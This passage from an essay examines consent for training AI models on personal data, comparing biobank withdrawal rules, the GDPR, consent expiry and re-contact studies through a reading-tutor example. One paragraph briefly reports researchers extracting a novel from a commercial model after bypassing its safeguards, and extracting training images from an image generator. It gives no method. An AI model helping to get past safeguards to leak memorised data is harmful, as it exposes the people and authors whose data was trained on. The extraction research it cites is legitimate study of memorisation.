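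An opt-out is still a poor substitute for consent, mainly because silence counts as permission. People who stay silent may be happy with the use, may not have heard of it, or may have given up on the form. Participants in the South Tyrol study hardly ever changed their settings, and most people in the Danish test of meta consent wanted private companies to ask them every time. If people with that preference leave the default alone, they will be recorded as willing, so a low opt-out rate is weak evidence that the remaining users agree.

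A person who refuses consent keeps her data out of the first training run, but someone who learns of the training a year later can usually keep it out only of later runs. Companies could narrow this gap by announcing each run some weeks in advance and accepting objections without requiring reasons, including from people who have no account. This would help people who follow such announcements, but not a woman whose emails were included because her brother connected his inbox.

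The argument from scale is much weaker for a company's own users. A chatbot company or social network that can notify every user of new terms can include a yes-or-no question about training in the same notice. Fewer users might agree than the company would like, but it can still ask them. Legitimate interest with an unconditional right to object may be the best workable arrangement for old web pages that mention millions of strangers. But with chatbot conversations or recordings of a named child, the company knows whom to ask, and the data is often far more personal.

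## What withdrawing consent reaches once a model has been trained

Under the GDPR, a parent who has consented to training can withdraw that consent, and the company can't refuse. The effect depends on what the withdrawal covers. Biobanks, which have dealt with this question for longer than AI developers, generally treat withdrawal as ending future use but not undoing past use.

UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from about 500,000 people, offers three levels of withdrawal. Under "no further contact", staff stop writing to the participant but continue to collect information from her health records. Under "no further access", they also stop collecting that information, but researchers can still use what she gave earlier. Only "no further use" stops researchers from using her samples and data, which UK Biobank then destroys. Participants don't have to give a reason for withdrawing,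 and very few have done so. Our Future Health, a newer British programme, has only two levels, which its *How can I leave the programme?* calls partial and full withdrawal.

The right to withdraw used to be much narrower. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) traces it to the Nuremberg Code, which let research subjects end an experiment only if they reached a state where continuing seemed impossible. The Declaration of Helsinki later allowed withdrawal at any time and without reprisal. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration, researchers were to handle a person's samples and genetic data as that person wished. Guidelines for epidemiologists then narrowed the right slightly in 2009. Researchers had to stop collecting new data about anyone who withdrew, but they could keep stored data if they had made this clear at the outset. The World Medical Association's Declaration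 of Taipei, which covers health databases and biobanks, lets people withdraw identifiable data at any time, but only from future use.

Withdrawing consent therefore does not undo finished studies. Melham and colleagues compared five large biobanks and concluded that information already included in an analysis stays there. *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* describes the same rule in studies from six countries. Biobanks differ more over ongoing research. HUNT, in Norway, lets current projects keep a withdrawn participant's de-identified data and samples, so that its partners can count on finishing their work. UK Biobank is now stricter than HUNT.

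### What UK Biobank asks of researchers who have trained a model

When a participant chooses "no further use", UK Biobank has to notify research teams without revealing who she is. According to UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022), each project gets its own set of participant codes, which only UK Biobank can trace back to a person. According to *Key concepts*, a guide from DNAnexus, the company that runs the biobank's online research platform, UK Biobank emails the withdrawn participants' codes to each affected team. The team must then leave those people out of further analyses. Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), teams promise to deal "promptly and appropriately" with withdrawals. If a team breaks that promise, UK Biobank can end the agreement and demand that the team return or destroy the data.

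Teams had considerable leeway in deciding what "promptly and appropriately" meant, as the researcher David Hinds remarked in *Handling of participant withdrawals in the future*, a thread on UK Biobank's forum. His team had received four notices between May 2023 and August 2025, with one gap of fifteen months. Someone who withdrew early in that gap could have stayed in the team's analyses for more than a year.

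UK Biobank now enforces withdrawals on its research platform, UKB-RAP. Its *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that, from 1 April 2026, teams get at least two weeks' notice and then lose access to certain files that include a withdrawn participant until they complete an update. The update doesn't change files that researchers have created or downloaded. A UK Biobank data analyst said on the forum that researchers have to clean up the files they've generated by the same deadline.

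It is unclear whether a trained model is one of those files. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher who trains a model on participants' data may keep, use and share the model, and must return its weights to UK Biobank for other researchers to use. But if the model could retrieve a participant's data or generate something equivalent, sharing it counts as giving direct access to participant data, which UK Biobank forbids. The researcher has to judge whether the model could do this.

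Neither these rules on AI nor the rules on withdrawal specify what happens to a trained model when a participant withdraws. If a team trained a model to predict heart disease in 2025 and a participant withdraws in 2026, the team has to drop her from its next analysis but has no clear duty to retrain the model. The AI rules suggest a sensible answer. If a model that can reproduce her records counts as participant data when the team wants to share it, it should also count as participant data when she withdraws. A model that produces only summary figures would count as a result, and the team could keep it.

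UK Biobank relies on legitimate interests rather than consent as its legal ground under UK data protection law. It still promises participants that it will stay within what they agreed to and that they can withdraw for any reason. An AI developer that relies on legitimate interests could make the same promises.

### Whether a person can give up the right

A developer might prefer that people agree never to withdraw consent. Most codes of research ethics rule out such agreements, but some philosophers think they are sometimes acceptable.

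In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Chwang imagines a safe drug that raises blood oxygen. Participants take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that the study will fail if anyone takes the clip off early, so the researcher can run it only if everyone promises to stay. Chwang thinks people should be allowed to make that promise, because autonomy includes the freedom to give up a right, as someone gives up lazy Saturday mornings by agreeing to help at a soup kitchen. A ban on such promises limits people's choices and may deprive them of a study they would have been glad to join.

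The philosopher Terrance McConnell has defended the opposite view, that the right to withdraw is inalienable. This view requires a reason why a refusal today outweighs an earlier agreement. The most plausible is that people can't know in advance what continuing will be like. Chwang would not accept that as a general rule, since it would also undermine ordinary contracts. A tenant who moves out early may still owe the rest of the rent, and few people think the landlord is coercing the tenant.

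*The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) argues that the right to withdraw should protect participants who know less than the researchers, can't hedge against a bad outcome, and face uncertainty that nobody can remove, and whose bodies the research may invade. The right also supports public trust. If it rests on these protections, it should be weaker where people need them less.

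Biobank research doesn't invade anyone's body after the sample has been taken, and some ethicists have concluded that the right to withdraw should be weaker there. Stefan Eriksson and Gert Helgesson, who emphasise that donors face no direct physical harm, have argued that a donor should need a good reason to withdraw. Søren Holm, who helped propose meta consent, has described the usual view, in which the right is unconditional and donors don't have to explain their decision. In *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, Helgesson and Linus Johnsson take a middle position. They find that autonomy, privacy, personal integrity and trust are sufficient grounds for the right, but they would let participants waive it in certain cases.

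Bodily invasion is the only item on Schaefer and Wertheimer's list that clearly doesn't apply to AI training. The reading-tutor company knows far more about its models than the parent does. Neither knows how people will use the weights in ten years, and the parent can do little to limit any resulting harm. So the case for a right to withdraw seems at least as strong for AI training as for a biobank.

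Chwang's argument would justify much less than a developer might want. It applies only when researchers tell people beforehand that they won't be able to leave, so a company whose terms don't mention withdrawal can't claim that users have waived it. The promise in the drug example lasts five minutes, and a comparable promise about training might be not to withdraw during a three-week training run, so that the company doesn't have to start again. A permanent waiver would go further and cover uses nobody has thought of yet. The parent also can't justify a permanent waiver by appealing to their own autonomy, because the voice belongs to the child.

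In the EU, a waiver of the right to withdraw consent would be useless to a company that relies on consent, because Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time.

### Whether running a model is a new use of the data

If withdrawal ends future use, it may seem obvious that it also reaches a model that the company is still running. The argument goes like this:

1. Withdrawing consent ends the future use of a person's data.
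2. Running a model trained on that data is a future use of the data.
3. So withdrawing consent reaches the model, and the company must either stop running it or remove the data's effect from it.

Biobank practice supports the first premise. The second depends on what "use" means. If using data includes benefiting from anything it helped to make, then a doctor who applies a risk score from a UK Biobank study is using every participant's data, and a single withdrawal would oblige doctors everywhere to stop applying the score, which no biobank requires.

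In a narrower sense, running a model uses a person's data only if the model still holds that data in a recoverable form. A person's data can't be recovered from a published average. If one of 500,000 participants has a blood pressure 50 points above the mean, she raises the average by about 0.0001 points, and nobody can work out her reading from the result. Her data can be recovered from a stored copy, even if the copy is compressed or encrypted. In this sense, the second premise is true only of models that resemble a stored copy.

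The weights of a large model can hold recognisable copies of some training records. In early 2026 Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported extracting almost the whole of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025, after bypassing its safeguards. Personal data can be extracted too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues made the image generator Stable Diffusion reproduce about a hundred of its training images, including a portrait of a named woman. These cases don't show that weights hold a copy of everything, because a famous novel appears many times in training data and Carlini's team looked among the most duplicated images. A record that occurs only once is much less likely to be reproduced.

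A failed attempt at extraction also doesn't settle whether a model has retained the data. Cooper and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 70B showed that a model can retain a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. For withdrawal, though, it is more useful to ask whether anyone could realistically get the data out. If no available method can turn a trace back into information about the child, that trace does little to make the model a copy of the recording.

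A model can also use someone's data without repeating any of it. If the tutor company built a speech synthesiser that could talk in the child's voice, every sentence it produced would imitate the child, including sentences the child never spoke. It would be odd to say that the use of the recordings had ended, so the second premise seems true of such a model even if it can't reproduce any clip.

Stem cell lines are another possible comparison. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes how a right to withdraw is hard to apply to these lines because they can grow indefinitely, spread around the world and give rise to many derivatives. Models spread in much the same way. But anyone who works with cells from a line is ordinarily working with the donor's genome, while a model may hold nothing recognisable from a particular person.

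Even when a model resembles a published result, the biobanks' reasons for leaving results alone only partly apply to it. One reason is that researchers can't pick out one person's contribution from a summary, which is often true of models as well. Another is that other scientists must be able to check completed work. That would justify keeping the old weights in an archive, but not selling access to them. HUNT's reason is that partners need to know they can finish a project, but a company may run a model for as long as it makes money, rather than until a project ends.

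A withdrawal should apply to a model if someone could realistically recover the person's data from it, or if it imitates that person. If neither is true, the company has a fair case for keeping the model, though the biobanks' example supports this less than it first seems to. The company could still promise more in the consent form, such as retiring each model after three years.

### What the GDPR requires

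European law produces a similar result through different rules. Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires a company to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, but leaves earlier processing lawful. Under Article 17, the company must then erase the person's data without undue delay, unless it has another legal ground for keeping it or an exception applies. One exception protects scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. A biobank might be able to rely on it, but a company selling a reading app would probably struggle to.

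The duty to erase covers only personal data. The child's recordings clearly qualify, so the company has to delete them. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB left national authorities to decide whether the weights also qualify, but it set a test. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set from it or that ordinary queries could bring such data out, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and they look at the company's own tests and records.

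If the model fails this test, storing and running it is itself a use of personal data, and the withdrawn consent no longer provides a legal ground. If the model passes, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The board takes this view even when an anonymous model was trained unlawfully, so the same presumably holds when someone withdraws a valid consent. A person whose data helped train a model may therefore have no claim on it under the GDPR.

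In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relations between them. On this view, a person can demand erasure of their data from a system's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. This is reasonable for records the model can't reproduce but hard to accept for those it can, since an MP3 file also contains only numbers and is still a recording. The Hamburg view would also let a company respond to a withdrawal of consent by filtering the model's outputs, but anyone who downloads published weights can run the model without the filter.

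In November 2025, two courts disagreed on a similar question in copyright law, whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in answer to simple prompts. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and the London judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

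The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, so their rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. Both courts cared about what remained in the weights after training, which fits the narrower sense of "use". But copyright protects works and the GDPR protects information about people, so a model that had learned a child's name and address could hold personal data without copying any work.

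### The "consent gap"

Pistilli and Trevelin are much more pessimistic. They argue that people can't meaningfully withdraw consent to training at all. This is one of three problems that make up what they call the "consent gap". The second is that nobody can foresee a model's outputs. The third is the "autonomy trap", in which someone who consents today enables systems that later narrow their choices. For example, a lender's model trained on their financial history may count that history against them, or a synthetic voice may be used to speak for them in ways they would reject.

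One argument against withdrawal begins with the traces that personal data leaves in a model's weights. Later training changes how those traces show up, so the model moves further from what the person agreed to. The model's outputs also spread and may become training data for other models.

Much of this is true, but withdrawal can still have an effect. A company can delete the recordings and leave them out of every later training run, which is roughly what "no further use" achieves at a biobank. Pistilli and Trevelin also suggest that residual effects may remain even after complete retraining. That can happen if the company reuses the old model's weights or outputs, or if other records contain the same information. If it starts again without any of these, the withdrawn recordings can't affect the new model.

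Removing a person's data from a model that has already been trained is difficult. Retraining is expensive, and Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) describes the cheaper methods of removing data as not ready for routine use in large production systems. The French data protection authority, CNIL, has recommended that developers who still have their training data retrain periodically to honour people's requests, unless this would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, especially for open models with no business behind them. Their doubt is reasonable for a volunteer project, but a company that replaces its model every two years can collect withdrawals and apply them all in the next training run.

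The autonomy trap also seems to be a reason to value withdrawal more. If consent can enable a system that works against the person years later, it matters more that she can keep her data out of the next version, even if the current one stays in use.

### The reading tutor's two models

Suppose that the parent's consent in 2026 covered both the 2027 model and its successor. What a withdrawal achieves depends on when the parent sends it:

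| | Parent withdraws in January 2029, before the company trains the successor | Parent withdraws in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | The company deletes them | The company deletes them |
| 2027 model | Withdrawal reaches it only if it can reveal or imitate the child | Withdrawal reaches it only if it can reveal or imitate the child |
| 2029 model | The company has to train it without the recordings | Withdrawal reaches it only if it can reveal or imitate the child |

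The 2027 model turns speech into text, so it can't imitate the child's voice, but it might still reveal something the child said. If the child once said their name and street while the app was listening, the company should play that clip with the name silenced and see whether the model fills it in. The company has to run this test before deleting the recordings, because it needs the clip. If the model writes the name, the company should stop running the model until the problem is fixed. If a thorough set of tests finds nothing, the company can reasonably consider the model a result of the training.

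The open release makes the tests harder to pass, because the company has to consider what anyone with the weights could do, including people with better tools than its own. One of them might use an old recording of the child to show that the company had trained on that voice, which would reveal that the child had probably used the app. But that person would already need to have the recording, and would learn little else. On its own, that seems a weak reason to switch off a tutor that other children are using, although a strict regulator might disagree.

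The 2029 model is a much simpler case if the parent withdraws in time, because the company is about to train anyway and loses almost nothing by leaving out one child's clips. But if the company builds on the 2027 model's weights or outputs, and that model can reveal the child's name, it may carry the name into the new model after the withdrawal. If the old model has passed its tests, building on it is more like building on a published finding. Even then, starting afresh would let the company truthfully tell the parent that the recordings played no part in the new model.

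A parent who waits until 2030 to withdraw consent can keep the recordings out of a third model, but not the second. A parent using the app would not have known to decide in 2029 unless the company wrote to parents before it started training.

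## Whether consent should expire

A withdrawal works only if somebody sends it. A parent who had forgotten the 2026 form had no reason to write to the reading-tutor company before it trained the 2029 model. If the consent had expired by then, the company would have had to stop using the recordings even if the parent never wrote.

### What a five-year term would stop

If the parent's form had said "this consent lasts five years", the consent would expire in 2031, when the child is 14. That wording doesn't specify whether the company would then lose permission to collect new recordings, to start new training runs with the old ones, or to keep running models it has already trained on them.

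| What ends in 2031 | What the company has to stop | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| New collection | Saving new recordings of the child for training | Train on the recordings it already has, and run all its models |
| New collection and new training runs | Also using the old recordings in any run that starts after the term ends | Run the 2027 and 2029 models |
| All of these and the use of trained models | Also running the 2027 and 2029 models, unless it can remove the recordings' effect | Run models that owe nothing to the recordings |

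Ending collection would hardly matter here, since few 14-year-olds still use a reading tutor. It would matter much more for a chatbot or an email service, which someone may use for decades. Ending new training runs would do more for the child, but it would come late, because five years is a long time for an AI company, though short for a biobank. By 2031 the company has trained two models and published the weights of one, all within the term, so the expiry would only keep the recordings out of a third model.

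Expiry would be hardest to carry out if it also ended the use of models already trained on the data. If 100,000 families gave five-year consents evenly over 2026, about 274 would expire every day in 2031. The company couldn't retrain its models daily, so it would probably have to retire them when the first consent expired. It would be simpler to give each model an end date, for example by promising all the families that the 2027 model will stop running by the end of 2031. The company could plan for that date before training, which it can't do for a withdrawal, so it's fairer to expect it to switch off a model on an agreed date than when one parent withdraws consent. But the company couldn't keep such a promise if it published the model's weights.

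### The argument for an end date

In 2025 two law scholars and a physician argued against open-ended consent to the use of health records in research. In their example, a healthy 25-year-old who sees little risk gives a sample to a biobank and lets researchers see her health records, including all future ones. Years later her records might include treatment for addiction or signs of domestic violence. She might refuse if someone asked her again, but usually nobody does, and she has probably forgotten that she agreed.

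More generally, the argument for expiry goes like this:

1. People's health, circumstances and values change, and so do the methods and purposes of research.
2. A consent from years ago may therefore no longer reflect what the person wants.
3. Researchers should not keep relying on such a consent if they could check it.
4. The right to withdraw does not solve the problem, because people who have forgotten that they consented won't use it.
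5. So consent should end after a set time unless the person renews it.

The three propose something narrower than this conclusion. They would amend the US privacy rule for health records so that researchers could see a person's identifiable future records only for a limited time, such as five years, before asking for consent again. If the person didn't renew, researchers would lose access to new entries but could still use the person's sample and the information already collected.

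This makes sense for health records, because the donor agreed to disclose things that hadn't happened yet. The child's recording is different because its contents are the same in 2031 as in 2026. In AI, a closer parallel to health records is someone who lets a chatbot company train on her conversations at 25, when she mostly asks about recipes, and at 32 starts telling the chatbot about a miscarriage. The permission she gave at 25 now covers much more private information. For an old recording, the case for expiry has to rest on new things people can do with it, or on a change in what the family wants.

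People may forget, but the 2025 proposal includes no figures on how many do. Participants in the South Tyrol study rarely made changes, which could equally mean that they were content.

The fact that people forget they consented is a better argument for reminders than for expiry. With a reminder, people learn that they once agreed and can still withdraw. If they ignore it, the use continues, whereas expiry stops the use until they renew consent. Expiry is justified only if silence should not count as continuing permission. That seems right when a company trains commercial products on a child's voice, but it is less clear when a public biobank holds a blood sample from an adult who wanted to help research.

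Expiry does have a practical advantage over reminders, because everyone who holds a copy of the consent can see when it ends. The US health department's *Guidance on HIPAA and Individual Authorization of Uses and Disclosures* (2018) gives the example of a heart researcher who gets a patient's permission to request records from every provider who has seen the patient in the past year. If the patient later writes to the researcher to revoke it, the privacy rule doesn't require the researcher to tell all the providers, and those who haven't heard may go on sending records. With an end date on the form, each provider would know when to stop. The same would be true of developers who pass a dataset to one another, as long as the date stays with the data.

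### Dates and events

In *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who proposed meta consent, argue that broad consent can expire even if nobody has set a date. They trace this to changes in methods, purposes, types of data and governance, which may eventually take the research so far from what donors had in mind that their consent no longer covers it.

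The meaning of the words on the form can change too. *Can we know if donor trust expires?* (Gille and Brall, 2021) cites an example from Holm and Ploug, who expect the understanding of "health-related research" to shift over time. A parent who agrees in 2026 to "improving our speech products" may be thinking of a tutor that makes fewer mistakes, but by 2031 the company's speech products might include one that clones voices.

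Manson, the main critic of meta consent, argued in *The case against meta-consent* that if broad consent tends to expire, as Ploug and Holm claim, it will also expire for people who choose it under meta consent. Meta consent would then become more like dynamic consent, and arguably even more burdensome and costly. Ploug and Holm replied that a national consent platform would solve the problem and avoid those costs.

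Manson's point counts against meta consent but doesn't show that broad consent lasts. A better defence of broad consent is that the biobank's review committee can notice when research has moved too far from what participants agreed to, but this defence is of little use to an AI company without such a committee.

If consent becomes outdated because circumstances change, a fixed expiry date is a poor proxy, since five years may pass without any important change and a single year may bring several. In the reading-tutor case, the open release in 2028 matters more than anything that happens in 2031. It would be more accurate to end consent when something relevant changes, such as the purpose, owner or method. If the company decided in 2029 to build a voice synthesiser, it would need fresh consent for that project immediately, two years before the five-year term ran out.

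Under European law, consent already stops being valid if the processing changes considerably. The European Data Protection Board also recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, but doesn't specify how long these should be.

If consent expires when a particular event happens, somebody has to decide whether it has happened, and that will usually be the company that stands to lose the data. A sale is easy to recognise, but engineers change their methods all the time, and ten small changes can add up to a large one without anyone thinking to ask the parent again at any step. If consent expires on a set date, nobody has to make that judgement, and the parent can put the date in a calendar.

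A consent form could combine both by listing a few events that are hard to dispute, such as a sale of the recordings, publication of the weights or a product that imitates voices, and adding a date to cover changes that nobody noticed. For AI training, the date should probably come sooner than five years. In the reading-tutor case, a two-year term would have run out in 2028, in time for the family to decide about the successor and perhaps about the open release.

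### What people and researchers would lose

One objection to expiry is that people can make an informed choice to give open-ended consent. "We may keep and use this indefinitely" is easier to understand than most of a consent form. A compulsory end date would override the decision of someone who read that and signed. It would also go against the wishes of donors like the UK Biobank participants who didn't want to be asked again.

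This objection is good against a ban on long terms but weaker against a short default. A company could set a default term of two years and let people choose a longer one, much as participants in South Tyrol agreed to 30 years of storage. Being well informed at the start also doesn't settle what is reasonable much later. For example, someone may sincerely tell a friend to keep a house key "for as long as you like" and still expect a phone call before the friend uses it eleven years later.

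It also matters who receives the open-ended consent. Gille and Brall ask whom a donor is trusting when she signs. The nurse who takes the form may die, the biobank may close, and the health system may become unrecognizable. In the very long run, she can only trust a future society that nobody can describe. A public health system has a good chance of existing in 30 years, but a company that makes a reading app may not last five, and the parent can't know who will own the recordings after that.

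Researchers worry instead about losing long-term data. Much of a biobank's value comes from following the same people for decades. If consent expired, the biobank would lose touch with some of them, and others would decline to renew. The five-year proposal argues that samples and older records would remain available, so research would lose only newer information. It also argues that a burden on researchers can't outweigh a participant's right to stop.

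The point about older records is convincing for their own proposal, but it wouldn't help if expiry also ended new studies of existing data. The appeal to the right to stop seems hasty. People with open-ended consent already have that right, and expiry would also remove people who would have continued but missed a letter when they moved house. The people lost this way may differ from those who stay. For example, a study of ageing that lost touch with people when they went into care homes would make old age look better than it is.

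AI developers usually lose less than epidemiologists when consent expires. A company training a reading tutor needs recordings of many nine-year-olds, but it doesn't need to record the same children as they grow up, so it can replace most expired recordings with new ones from other children. This would be harder for children with a rare speech disorder, because their recordings are scarce, and the tutor might help these children most. Some models, such as those that predict disease from decades of health records, do need data on the same people over time, as epidemiologists do.

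### Time limits that already exist

American health privacy law requires a patient's authorisation to say when it expires, but doesn't require a fixed time limit. Under the privacy rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a patient's written authorisation to share her records must include "an expiration date or an expiration event". For research, including a research database, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accepts "end of the research study" or "none". A form can also state that the authorisation lasts until the patient revokes it, which counts as an expiration event. Hospitals must give patients a copy of what they signed, but don't have to remind them that they can revoke it.

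The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people in the United States, is similar. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a broad consent form must describe how long an institution may store identifiable information or samples and how long researchers may use them. Either period may be indefinite, but the form must at least tell donors so.

Like the GDPR, the biobank laws of Sweden and Finland set no fixed term for consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), which establishes the European Health Data Space, a public body may give researchers a permit to use health records for at most ten years, and they can apply for up to ten more. This limit applies to the permit, not to anyone's consent, so another team can apply to use the same records when the first team's permit ends, and a patient's data could stay in use for much longer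 than 20 years. However, a public body must review each project again before extending it, which an open-ended consent form does not guarantee.

The limits AI companies set on how long they store data have some of the effects of expiry, since a company can't use a deleted chat in another training run. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025, for example, it introduced a five-year retention period for the chats of users who allow training and kept the 30-day period for those who don't. But a model trained on a chat before its deletion can still be in use years later. Each new chat also starts its own five-year period, so the permission to collect chats continues until the user changes the setting.

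### Licences for voices and faces

A bill in the US Congress would set much stricter limits, but only for digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give people the right to authorise replicas of themselves. A licence from a living adult would be valid for at most ten years, and it would have to be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A 2026 bill in the New Mexico Legislature has the same ten-year limit for adults.

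For someone under 18, a licence under the federal bill could last at most five years and would end on the person's 18th birthday if that came sooner. A court would also have to approve it. Neither these requirements nor those for adults would apply to licences under a collective bargaining agreement that deals with digital replicas.

Suppose the tutor company wants to sell audiobooks in a synthetic version of the child's voice. A licence signed in 2026, when the child is nine, would have to end by 2031. One signed in 2032, when the child is 15, would end in 2035, on the child's 18th birthday, even if the contract named a later date.

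After a licence ended, the company could keep selling an audiobook it had already made under the licence, on the same terms, but it couldn't publish a new one in the child's voice. It would apparently have to stop offering a synthesiser built to speak in that voice, because the bill requires authorisation for products designed mainly to imitate a particular person. A consent form for training could make the same distinction between finished recordings and a model that can produce more of them. The bill would not affect the reading tutor itself, which does not imitate anyone, and it does not regulate training as such.

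The main case for these limits is probably that people sign such contracts when they are young or short of money and can't tell what their voice will be worth later. Forgetting matters less, since few singers forget that they have licensed their voice. An end date also helps the singer more than the European parent, because a licence is usually harder to end than GDPR consent is to withdraw. But a parent who clicks "agree" in an app has no agent or lawyer either, and knows even less about what the company may do with the voice.

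None of this is in force. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Consent after the person has died

A person who has died can neither withdraw consent nor renew it. UK Biobank's consent form addresses this by having participants permit the use of their information "even after my incapacity or death". The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, although EU countries may pass their own rules. A company that trains on a user's chats may therefore have fewer duties after she dies.

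The argument for expiry is weaker in one respect after a donor dies, because she can no longer change her mind. Gille and Brall suggest that her trust can outlast her, since many people donate data in the hope of helping future generations, and their children may remember why they did it. But methods and institutions keep changing. A fixed end date would prevent uses she would have hated, but it would also stop research she would have welcomed, because nobody could renew her consent. It is better to ask people while they are alive. Gille and Brall recommend discussing use after death explicitly when asking for consent, as the South Tyrol study already does.

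Under the NO FAKES bill, the right to authorise replicas would pass to a person's heirs for ten years after the death. The heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office and showing that the voice or likeness was still in authorised public use. The ten-year limit on licences applies only during a person's life, so a singer's heirs might be able to license the singer's voice for longer than the singer could. Most people leave no recordings that anyone sells, so their heirs would have little evidence of public use, and the right would end ten years after the death.

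## Asking again, and what to do when nobody answers

Many people never reply when a company or biobank asks them to renew their consent. Few of those who reply refuse, so how much data remains available after a renewal request depends mostly on how the rules treat people who don't reply.

### Asking 1,833 people a second time

In 2010 researchers in Detroit wrote to people who had given DNA for three lung cancer studies. Some of them had heard little or nothing from the researchers for ten years. The US National Institutes of Health had begun to require the studies it funds to submit genetic data to dbGaP, a database for sharing such data with other researchers, and the original consent forms predated that rule. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, describe how the team posted a letter and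 a form, telephoned anyone who hadn't answered after a month, and kept calling for two to three months. They tried to reach 1,833 living people:

| Outcome | People | If silence means no | If silence means yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the form | 775 | Kept | Kept |
| Refused | 98 | Lost | Lost |
| Could not be found | 678 | Lost | Kept |
| Agreed by phone but never returned the form | 252 | Lost | Kept |
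| Too ill to respond | 30 | Lost | Kept |
| Total lost | | 1,058 | 98 |

About 89% of the 873 people who gave a clear answer agreed, but if silence counts as refusal, the database loses 58% of the people the team looked for. The team did count silence as refusal, even from people who had moved house. The only exception was for 627 participants who had died, whose data the local ethics board allowed the team to share.

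The team also found some groups harder to reach than others. It reached 72% of white participants but only 56% of Black participants, and 68% of women but only 48% of men. Younger people were harder to find than older ones. Once reached, these groups agreed at similar rates. Black participants made up 54% of the people the team looked for but only 40% of those who signed, and refusals contributed almost nothing to this shift from a mostly Black group to a mostly white one. If the team had counted people who didn't respond as consenting, the Black share would have stayed at about 55%.

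Asking was also expensive, at about $48 for each person the team tried to reach, or roughly $113 for each signed form. In nearly half of the sampled call logs that recorded a conversation, the participant had forgotten being in the original study, which supports the worry that people can't withdraw from something they don't remember.

A similar exercise in Seattle went much better. Ludman and colleagues asked 1,340 members of a long-running study of ageing for permission to put their data in dbGaP. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015) report in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* that 1,159 agreed, 152 declined and 29 turned out to be ineligible. About 88% of those who answered agreed, nearly the same share as in Detroit, but the study lost only 14% of its members. The Seattle researchers had stayed in touch with their participants and asked some of them face to face.

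### What silent people would have said

In a Dutch trial that isolated the effect of the default, *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016) gave two groups of hospital patients a similar explanation and leaflet about research on leftover tissue. One group had to return a form to allow the research, and the other to prevent it. One patient in each group refused, but 172 of the 440 who had to opt in never returned the form. Researchers could therefore use tissue from 61% of the opt-in group, compared with 99.8% of the opt-out group. About 70% of respondents in both groups felt well informed.

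Lutomski and Manders (2024) report in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* that another Dutch hospital asked 101,437 new patients whether researchers could use their records and leftover samples. About 65% agreed, 8% refused and 27% didn't answer. In the first months, staff tried to call 700 of those who hadn't answered. Of those who then gave an answer, 316 agreed and 47 refused. Many had missed the question or thought they had already said yes.

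If the 27,164 silent patients would have split the same way as those who answered, counting silence as no would exclude about 23,600 people who would have agreed, while counting it as yes would include about 3,500 who would have refused. This estimate is rough because the hospital failed to reach nearly half of the people on its list, and they may think differently.

So most silence probably isn't refusal, but a low opt-out rate still isn't good evidence of agreement. Before 2020 the same hospital used patients' data unless they objected, and fewer than 1% did. An internal check under that system found that roughly nine in ten patients didn't know about the research. When the hospital started asking, about 11% of those who answered refused. The same doubt applies to HUNT, the Norwegian health study, which contacted 61,426 participants about adding genetic research. Only 1.9% withdrew, but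 we can't tell from that figure how many of the others had read the letter.

### Which mistake is worse

The main argument for treating silence as no is that a person whose data a company uses against her wishes has lost control of it, while someone left out by accident usually loses little and can join again later. People also care about being asked, even when they would agree. Trinidad, Fullerton and colleagues (2011), in *Research Practice and Participant Preferences*, surveyed 365 of the Seattle participants who had said yes. Of these, 90% said it was important that the researchers had asked, and 40% would have found an opt-out unacceptable. The people who said no weren't in that survey and may feel more strongly.

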